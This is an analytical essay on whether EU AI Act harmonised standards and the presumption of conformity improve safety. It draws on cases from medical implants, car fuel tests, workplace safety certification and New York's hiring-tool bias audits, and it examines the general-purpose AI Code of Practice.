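Besides competing with *y*, *x* prevents harm, and some firms do very little of it. Firm G, another firm in the invented example, spends almost nothing on compliance because it expects that no authority will work out what "appropriate" accuracy means for its product. A standard then leads it to spend €300,000 on *x*, which prevents €600,000 of harm a year.

Firm E caused €1.2 million of extra harm a year by giving up *y*. If its work on *x* protects applicants as well as before, the standard still reduces total harm as long as there are more than two firms like G for every firm like E. Firms like F could also determine whether total harm rises or falls, depending on what the standard costs.

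*Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (Lawo, Neifer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven AI practitioners in Germany. One, a product manager at a large retail software company, predicted that some firms would ignore the rules if nobody checked. He also thought the Act was worded too vaguely for anyone to check. A standard gives an inspector something specific to look for.

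Standards are voluntary, so a careless firm can decline to follow one, but it may find this difficult. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel explain in *European AI Standards* (2025) that authorities can come to treat a departure from a standard as a sign that the product breaks the law, which they call a "negative presumption". They object to it, with good reason, because it penalises firms whose own methods are as good as the standard or better. But the same pressure would make a voluntary standard, in effect, a minimum requirement for Firm G.

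Standards can also save firms money they would otherwise spend without improving safety. According to Kilian and colleagues, a provider without a standard or common specification to follow has to rely on long legal memoranda backed by technical experts' opinions. Bisconti and Galisai similarly write that, without standards, each provider would have to "invent its own proof of adequacy". If Firm F pays lawyers €200,000 to argue that its sample of applicants is large enough, the applicants are no better off. Legal uncertainty can therefore push firms toward legal defensibility at least as strongly as a standard does.

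Authorities would benefit from evidence they can compare. If 40 providers of hiring tools all reported the same measure of bias, an unusually bad result would stand out, even if the standard set no limit. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could also require providers to supply a test environment in which outsiders can repeat the tests. An independent laboratory could then check the reported figure, which would leave less room for legal argument.

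Comparable evidence should also make it easier to learn which safety measures work. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that methods for assessing AI risks are still immature, and that the Act should at first serve as a framework for finding out which technical and organisational measures are appropriate. If a shared test misses a fault in one hiring tool, authorities can check the others for it and the committee can improve the test.

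Economic models give different answers about what a legal minimum does to firms that already exceed it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers firms that build products on an AI model bought from another company. A rule on the safety of the finished product changes nothing if firms already do better than the rule requires. A rule on the AI model behaves differently. The provider of the model has to invest more, and the firms that use it invest less themselves, according to the formula

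*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ)

Here *k* is a firm's own investment, *k*ₘ is the level of safety it aims for, and *n*^ρ is the contribution of a provider that invests *n*. With invented values of *k*ₘ = 10 and ρ = 0.5, a provider that invests 16 contributes 4, and the firm adds 6. If a rule makes the provider invest 36, the provider contributes 6 and the firm adds only 4, so the finished product's safety stays at 10.

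*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also models a developer of general-purpose technology that specialists then adapt, with regulation setting a minimum for their investment in safety. It finds that a weak minimum can make matters worse. This could happen if the developer invests less because it knows the law will make the specialists add some safety later.

The difference between regulating a product's safety and regulating one contribution to it applies here too, although neither model deals with the presumption of conformity. If a standard set a maximum error rate for a hiring tool, any work that reduced errors would help the firm meet it. If the standard instead required particular records and tests, only those would count, and the firm could cut something else to fund them. This is an argument for standards that set measurable results where a committee can agree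 on them. Kilian and colleagues also recommend such standards, mainly because they let firms choose the most efficient method.

### What AI firms have reported

The most detailed direct evidence comes from interviews that Kilian and colleagues published in March 2025. They spoke to 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, a French developer of language models. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 staff and worked in sectors including healthcare, finance, manufacturing and defence. The interviews covered how the organisations were preparing for the coming standards, what they expected compliance to cost, and which parts they found unclear.

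AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company put the cost of certification at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. For a startup with 15 employees, even one additional compliance officer is a large expense. Most of the organisations also said the tight timetable could divert resources from core development.

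That last answer may not support the argument about *x* and *y*, because core development includes new features as well as safety. If compliance work delays a feature, applicants may lose nothing. The paper doesn't report how much the organisations spent on safety work outside compliance, or whether they planned to cut it.

The companies said they didn't know what evidence would satisfy an authority, especially on bias and robustness, which supports the case for standards. One manufacturer could document how it developed its systems but was unsure which methods of validating their performance would be acceptable. A firm in that position may well put its effort into documentation because it knows how to do that. A standard with clear tests would give it a reason to improve validation too.

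Some providers were planning to voluntarily follow the standards for high-risk systems to reduce their uncertainty and liability. Legal defensibility is part of their motive, but the result could still be more testing of products that the law barely regulates. Opinions on safety were mixed. Established healthcare and legal technology companies thought regulation could strengthen trust in their products, and one defence company expected the standards on risk management and transparency to make its systems safer. Emerging companies were more worried about barriers to innovation.

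These answers should be read with some caution. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, while Jäck works for an institute linked to a venture capital firm. Companies that want a later deadline also have a reason to give high cost estimates. Most importantly, the interviewees were describing what they expected from standards that didn't exist yet.

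The seven practitioners who spoke to Lawo and colleagues in July and August 2024 were in the same position. Several expected a lot of documentation work. One engineer described building an extra software layer that records how a company uses AI and stores the records in an "audit-proof" form. Such records would help the company defend itself, and also help it find out what went wrong after a bad decision.

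The retail product manager thought it was fine to do more than the law required for its own sake, but he wanted a competitive advantage from it and wondered whether his company wanted "to be ethically better than Amazon". In the budget example, that amounts to asking how much of the benefit his own company would receive. One manager's comment proves little, but this is the kind of calculation that leads Firm E to stop.

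Companies are more positive about having common rules at all. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, startups, associations and civil society groups. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief on the same subject, reports that companies think a single European framework creates a level playing field and strengthens public trust. The companies were talking about the AI Act as a whole, so their views are only weak evidence about standards.

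Many firms will probably look for the cheapest way to comply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines tools that help firms work out what the Act requires of them, and describes the tools as an economical way to deal with the difficulty of complying. A small firm without a lawyer could usefully learn from such a tool that its product is high-risk, but it could also mistake a completed questionnaire for evidence that the product is safe.

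At least until recently, many firms spent little time on compliance. In a survey of 15 respondents reported in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), only one organisation had fully implemented and monitored internal requirements for the AI Act, while 40% were experimenting with implementation or adapting their processes. Almost half spent less than 10 hours a month mapping and checking their legal obligations, including those under data protection law. The sample is tiny, but 10 hours a month can hardly have displaced much safety work. The pressure on budgets should grow as December 2027 approaches, when the duties for hiring tools begin to apply.

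## What happened when other industries were regulated through standards and tests?

Compliance improved safety in some industries and did little in others. US workplaces with a certified safety management system had fewer injuries. But cars that used far less fuel in the laboratory used only slightly less on the road, and a French company with an approved quality system sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but few employers published one. Compliance did more where someone measured the harm itself, inspected without warning, or could hold the firm financially liable.

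### Certified implants, unapproved silicone

On 1 December 2008, Elisabeth Schmitt received silicone breast implants in Germany made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, and in 2012 Schmitt had the implants removed. With PIP insolvent, she sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system, for €40,000.

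EU law had put PIP's implants in the highest risk class for medical devices since 2003, so the company could not declare them safe on its own. Under the procedure PIP used, a notified body had to audit its quality system and examine a file describing how the company designed and made the product. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually known as *Schmitt*, sets out the rules, including a presumption of conformity. If a manufacturer's quality system implemented the relevant harmonised standards, the notified body had to presume that the system met the law.

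TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using an approved silicone.

PIP's written procedures may have been good, but they didn't describe the products leaving the factory. An auditor who reads procedures on an agreed date can't easily notice the mismatch.

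Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether TÜV Rheinland should have done more. The EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, although the law allowed them to do all three. They did have to act "with all due diligence". Once there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take every step needed to determine whether its certificate could remain in force.

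That duty has limited effect because it begins when evidence of a problem appears, and a notified body that announces its visits and tests nothing is unlikely to find such evidence.

The court also held that the procedure existed to protect patients, but that EU law gave them no right to compensation from a careless notified body. National law determined whether they could claim compensation, and national courts disagreed. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV Rheinland liable to French patients in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. The German courts that had heard such cases by then had all rejected them. Someone harmed by a facial recognition system that a notified body had approved could face the same uncertainty, because the AI Act requires notified bodies to carry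 liability insurance but gives injured people no claim against them.

The PIP case is a close legal match for the AI Act, since it involved a quality system, harmonised standards and a presumption of conformity. It is a poor match for most firms' behaviour, because PIP broke the rules deliberately and most firms don't. The fraud still shows that an audit of procedures proves little about a product. A provider of hiring software could similarly keep an excellent file on the version it tested, then sell a later one retrained on cheaper data. Providers of hiring tools also assess themselves, so they wouldn't face even announced visits like the eight PIP received.

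### Fuel tests and real roads

Cars offer better evidence on the gaming of tests, because researchers could compare official results with performance on the road. The legal arrangement was different, though, with no harmonised standard and no presumption of conformity. Under type approval, authorities approve a model after a prescribed test, and the fuel test was the same for every car.

Until 2007, little depended on the result of the emissions test. That year the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, which no manufacturer met at the time. It made the limit law in 2009 and enforced it from 2012. Manufacturers that kept selling the same cars would have paid fines averaging €1,250 per vehicle. Several countries also began to base car taxes on emissions.

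Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured what cars used on the road. Their data came from a Dutch company whose customers pay for fuel with a card and type in their odometer reading at the pump. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. For each purchase they calculated

gap = (*r* − *l*) / *l*

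where *r* is consumption on the road and *l* is the official laboratory rating. If a driver buys 45 litres after driving 750 kilometres, the car has used 6 litres per 100 kilometres. With an official rating of 4 litres, the gap is 50%.

On-road fuel consumption exceeded the official figure by an average of about 12% for the oldest models, released around 1998, and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models. On the road, it fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement measured in the laboratory since the policy began was false. The rest was real, so the policy did save some fuel.

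Independent laboratories ran the tests, but the manufacturers paid them, and the rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars. According to media and industry accounts, manufacturers removed side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to the test's fixed sequence of speeds. The gap widened considerably for every manufacturer in the data, which suggests that the problem was the test rather than a few dishonest companies.

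The study can't fully prove that the policy caused the gaming. The EU announced the limit years ahead and applied it to every manufacturer, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Most of the drivers also had company cars. But the timing is consistent with the policy causing the gaming, and the increase in the gap remained in every check. When Reynaert and Sallee allowed for the possibility that fuel consumption changes as cars age, the estimated increase for 2014 models fell from 41 to 34 percentage points.

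Their main conclusion is that car buyers probably gained. Preparing a test car is cheaper than building a better engine, and in their simulations manufacturers passed on enough of the saving in lower prices to outweigh what buyers lost from misleading fuel ratings. They estimate that the missing emission cuts across Europe were worth $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, a loss that fell on everyone affected by the climate.

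The people harmed by hiring software are also not the ones who buy it, so customers may do little to discourage gaming, even if they find out about it.

The car test was a single prescribed test that decided whether a manufacturer complied, which the draft AI standards mostly lack. The evidence therefore suggests that a maximum error rate would not solve the problem by itself. A provider that chooses its own test applications could prepare them as carefully as manufacturers prepared test cars, for instance by leaving out CVs with unusual layouts. A provider that also sets its own limit, as the draft risk management standard allows, can pick one its software already meets, so it has no need to game the test.

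Enforcement may reduce gaming. *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017), by the vehicle emissions research organisation ICCT, compared several countries and found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption had grown relatively little in the United States, where authorities fined manufacturers for misstating fuel economy. The gap grew most in the EU, which had no central authority to order recalls or impose fines. However, Reynaert and Sallee point out that US law was also much more explicit about how to prepare the test car. The comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of a stricter test.

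### Do certified firms become safer?

EN 18286 is most comparable to other management-system standards, which also specify a firm's procedures rather than the results it should achieve. One of these was OHSAS 18001, which covered health and safety at work and was the basis for today's ISO 45001. If certified workplaces have fewer injuries, certification may have made them safer, or safe workplaces may have been more likely to seek certification.

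Suppose certified factories average 6 injuries a year and uncertified ones 10. Certification seems to prevent 40% of injuries. But suppose the certified factories already averaged only 8 before they applied, and that similar factories without a certificate went from 8 to 7.5 over the same period. Comparing 6 with 7.5 is fairer, and gives a reduction of 20%. The 40% figure includes the difference between 8 and 10, which existed before certification.

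Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification then cut the number of cases by an estimated 20%. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%.

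BSI, which sells certification, says the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces and "conclusively" proved that such a standard makes workplaces safer. "Conclusively" is too strong, because matching can only allow for differences that appear in the data. If a factory hired an excellent safety manager who both reduced accidents and applied for the certificate, some of the manager's effect would look like an effect of certification. Still, the study is much better evidence than a simple comparison, and it shows that a procedural standard can come with a real fall in harm.

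Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found a similar result for 211 listed US manufacturers. The firms' safety improved by more than expected after certification, especially where operations were complex and closely linked. Sales growth, productivity and profitability also improved, so the firms had commercial reasons to take the standard seriously.

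Results from Spain are less encouraging. Across 5,147 firms, certification to the same standard was only loosely related to accident rates, and certificates were more common in industries with worse accident records. Selection can therefore work in either direction, since firms in a dangerous industry may seek certificates because their customers are worried.

A certificate also doesn't show how seriously a firm applies the standard. Research published in 2011 on ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, assessed how well individual facilities had put its requirements into practice. Certified facilities that did this well had better environmental performance than comparable uncertified ones, while those that did it badly performed no better. Across the whole sample, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly.

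Firms seem to choose how fully to comply with a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that their compliance depended on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what sanctions they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. Certification alone didn't make these firms comply fully.

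EN 18286 resembles these standards in content, but two differences make the good American results harder to apply to hiring tools. First, US employers bear part of the cost of a workplace injury, through insurance premiums and lost working time. This makes them more like Firm F in the earlier budget example, while providers of hiring tools are more like Firm E. Second, outside auditors examine a firm before it gets an OHSAS or ISO certificate, whereas a provider can claim the presumption of conformity without one.

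*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) provides a small piece of direct evidence on AI. Three researchers in Austria rebuilt software that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an interactive art installation, and assessed it themselves with a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The questionnaire is not a harmonised standard. In their first attempt, the data contained too little information on race and age to judge whether the software was fair. After they adapted the datasets, technical tests exposed further problems, including inconsistent performance. The improved version was more accurate and met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the only two of six areas they examined.

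Self-assessment clearly helped in this case, but the researchers had no customers waiting and no reason to hide a bad result. A company with a release date and customers waiting does have a reason to hide bad results when it assesses its own work.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software. According to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

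An independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group. If it advances 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure, though it may still break other discrimination laws.

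*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how employers responded in the first few months. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the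 employer is ignoring the law, has interpreted the law as not applying to it, or doesn't use such a tool. The researchers call this "null compliance".

The published results looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. This may be because employers with bad results kept them private. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Withholding an audit could cost an employer less than publishing it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year for one violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

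*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, lasting more than a year, for every published audit. By November 2024 it had found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This result is less favourable than the earlier figure but contradicts it less than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to place it in the 53%.

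Many audits also rested on poor data. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, so the auditors left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* people in a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

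Suppose that, besides the 100 women of whom the tool selected 40, another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or about 27%, if all 50 were women the tool rejected, and 90 / 150, or 60%, if all 50 were women it selected. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2, so an applicant can learn very little from the published 0.8.

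On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The law allows audits to use test data when an employer has too little real data, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit can't measure how the tool treats people. One software company nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

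The city did little to correct any of this. In June 2025, Commissioner Mayuga told the city council that the department had received few complaints about the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed, and was taking an "education-first approach".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's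 staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for a company that carries out bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers, so both have an interest in making the legal risk sound serious. But the test calls and the 17 potential violations come from the comptroller.

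Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes the department as having more money and staff and taking a more aggressive approach across its work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

The New York law is the closest of these cases to the AI Act in subject, but it regulates employers, while most of the Act's duties fall on providers. The Act is also harder to avoid. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But the provider must document its reasons, and the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which probably include most software that ranks applicants.

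The Act also handles test results differently. Providers put them in a technical file, which authorities can demand but providers don't have to publish. A provider therefore has less to fear from recording a bad result. But outsiders can't check the file, so much more depends on the authorities.

### When compliance tracked safety

Independent measurement of outcomes, unannounced checks, and liability for harm help explain why the results differed so much. These conditions often occurred together, and a handful of cases can't show how much each contributed.

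The strongest evidence is for measuring outcomes. Researchers could tell whether safety certificates worked because American employers record injuries whether or not they have a certificate. Reynaert and Sallee could measure the gap between official fuel ratings and real consumption because card payments recorded how much fuel drivers bought. If they had used only the official ratings, the policy would have looked very successful.

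Nobody keeps such a record for hiring tools, because employers rarely learn how good a rejected applicant would have been. An authority could get around this by sending a tool pairs of applications that are identical except for a year of parental leave. It could then see whether the tool consistently ranked the application with the leave lower, without knowing which applicants were qualified. This would be like measuring a car's fuel use on the road, provided the authority tested the version that employers were using.

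Surprise matters because firms prepare for checks they expect, though the evidence for this is thinner. Announced visits to PIP failed to expose the silicone for ten years, but no court established that an unannounced visit would have exposed it. A better example is New York, where the department could point to how few complaints it received until the comptroller's unannounced test calls showed that most callers never reached it.

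The EU applied this lesson to medical devices in its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the law in *Schmitt* and requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits and allows them to run extra tests, but it doesn't require unannounced visits. Market surveillance authorities have stronger powers under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. They can inspect a firm without warning or obtain its product under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do both remotely. However, they don't have to use these powers, and New York's department could also have looked for violations on its own initiative.

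Liability had more mixed effects. It encourages safety only if hiding a problem costs a firm more than finding and fixing it. It seems to have helped where firms paid for the harm itself, as American employers partly do for injuries. It was little use against PIP, which had no money left when patients sued. In New York, fear of being sued probably made hiring software harder to check, because an employer could reduce its legal risk by hiding evidence of bias.

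The EU's new product liability rules give the maker of an insulin pump a financial reason not to hide evidence, but they do much less to deter the provider of a biased hiring tool, because they don't cover discrimination by itself. A medical device maker also usually answers to a notified body that can inspect it without notice, and hospitals report injuries. A patient with an AI-controlled pump therefore has more reason than a job applicant to expect that a compliant product is safe.

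## Does the presumption reach general-purpose AI models?

The presumption can legally cover general-purpose AI models, but no developer can use it yet because the Commission has not cited a standard for them. Until then, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but is weaker than a presumption. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and the Commission is now questioning them about safety incidents.

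### A rule without a standard

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. Article 53 generally requires their providers to document the model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause harm on a large scale, must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk.

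Article 40(1) also covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It refers to the sections that contain them, so the doubt about EN 18286 doesn't arise here.

The Act extends the presumption to general-purpose AI models, but no harmonised standard covers them yet. All ten areas in the Commission's 2025 request concern high-risk systems. The Commission's FAQ describes the standards in development as focusing on those systems and lists no request for standards on models. If the Commission made such a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would be cited in the Official Journal around June 2030.

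Common specifications create the same presumption as harmonised standards and could be quicker. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, an overview on a Portuguese government website, lists common specifications for model providers' duties among the measures the Commission may adopt.

### What the Code requires

The European Commission released the three-chapter General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission, any provider of a general-purpose model can use the chapters on transparency and copyright to demonstrate compliance with Article 53. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models fall under Article 55.

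That last chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. A developer first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and control systemic risks. It must always consider four risks: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it sends a report justifying that decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After release, it must monitor the model and report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

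Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

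### What a signature is worth

*Article 55.2*, on myctrl.tools, gives developers of the most advanced models three ways to show that they comply. Article 53(4) does the same for the duties that apply to all model providers.

| | Signing and following the Code | Following a cited standard (none exists for models) | Using other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | The provider "may rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance | The Commission presumes compliance with the duties the standard covers | The provider must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance |
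| If the evidence is inconclusive | The provider probably has to persuade the Commission | The Commission has to accept that the provider complies | The provider has to persuade the Commission |
| Effect on a fine | The Commission must take the provider's commitments into account | The Act has no specific rule | The Act has no specific rule |

Suppose a signatory follows every step in the Code and concludes that its new model gives attackers little help, and the AI Office's testers doubt this but can't disprove it. If the developer had followed a cited standard covering the relevant duty, the Commission would have to treat that duty as met. Under the Code, the Commission can still ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards.

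The practical difference is probably smaller. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The opinion isn't binding, but the Commission also enforces the rules on models. If it fined a developer that had followed the Code faithfully, it would have to explain why its own opinion was wrong.

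As adopted in 2024, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Even an approved code would not provide a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes in its FAQ as "unique to harmonised standards".

Signing also has practical benefits. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that other providers might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that breaks a commitment in the Code doesn't automatically break the law, because fines depend on breaches of the Act, but it would find it harder to argue that it had complied with the Act.

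The Code may still influence companies that refuse to sign it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". His firm represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office, so he has seen these requests from the companies' side. If he is right, the AI Office assesses Meta against a text that Meta rejected. This resembles the "negative presumption" that Kilian and colleagues criticised in the case of standards.

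Providers may rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published", but a standard gives no presumption until the Commission cites it. For EN 18286, about two and a half months passed between publication and citation. If the wording is read literally, a similar delay would leave model developers with neither the Code nor a presumption. However, the AI Act recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya links the presumption to a published standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable. A court would therefore probably let developers rely on the Code until that assessment was complete.

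### One commitment on paper and in practice

Like the draft risk management standard, the Code lets the developer set the most important limit. Each signatory defines in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, usually by describing capabilities that its model must not have without stronger safeguards. The AI Office receives the reasoning and can challenge it, so the limit is less private than one set by a hiring firm that assesses itself. But two developers could still choose very different limits.

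Whether the Code rewards a good document or lower risk depends on the commitment. Commitment 8, on who is responsible for managing risk inside the company, contains elements of both. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains its three measures:

- **Measure 8.1** requires the company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. The company describes the arrangement in its framework.
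- **Measure 8.2** requires appropriate resources for the people with these responsibilities, including staff, money, information and computing power.
- **Measure 8.3** requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture, in which people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

Suppose two developers each appoint a chief risk officer and publish the same organisation chart. The charts would look equally good under Measure 8.1 even if one officer has 60 staff, can run large tests on an unreleased model and has twice delayed a launch, while the other has three staff and sees the test results a day before release.

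The AI Office could use Measure 8.2 to find the difference if it asked for budgets and computing logs. It would still have to decide how much is "appropriate", a word that causes the same problem in the rules for high-risk systems. Measure 8.3 is even harder to check, because a company can hold a training day on speaking up about risks and then deny an engineer a promotion for speaking up.

American judges faced a similar problem with employers' anti-discrimination policies, and often accepted a policy without examining whether it worked. The AI Office is in a better position because it can question the company before anyone is harmed. The Commission's report also helps by listing which parts of Commitment 8 a company should implement first and giving a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, although that is the measure a company can most easily satisfy on paper.

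There is little evidence on how signatories have carried out the commitment. The Commission's report interprets the text and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, but doesn't grade individual companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares leading developers' published commitments and practices with the Code's third draft. The comparison was made before anyone had signed, so it is a useful baseline but not evidence of later compliance. If a company already did most of what the Code requires before signing, a good record afterwards doesn't show that the Code made it safer.

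Companies have also described their own compliance. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such a description helps outsiders find the relevant policies, but it can't show whether staff followed them when a deadline was close.

Incident reporting provides harder evidence, because outsiders can compare a company's reports with events they learn about independently. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May 2026. OpenAI did notify the EU about a later incident, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One missed report is weak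 evidence of how well OpenAI controls risk in general, but it does show that a company can sign the Code, write a framework and still fail to do something the framework is supposed to ensure.

### Did large companies weaken the Code?

In spring 2025, while the AI Code of Practice was still being drafted, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of weakening the rules on advanced AI. They based their report on interviews and lobbying documents. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* summarises their case and the Commission's reply.

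Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code, and about 1,000 participants could comment. The campaigners said that model developers also attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part. Civil society groups, publishers and small firms were mostly limited to voting for questions and comments by emoji on an online platform. The campaigners called these differences "structural advantages".

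Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. His account is hard to reconcile with developer-only workshops, if the campaigners described them correctly. But the drafters had a legitimate reason to meet developers separately, since they needed to know how companies test their models and which measures were feasible.

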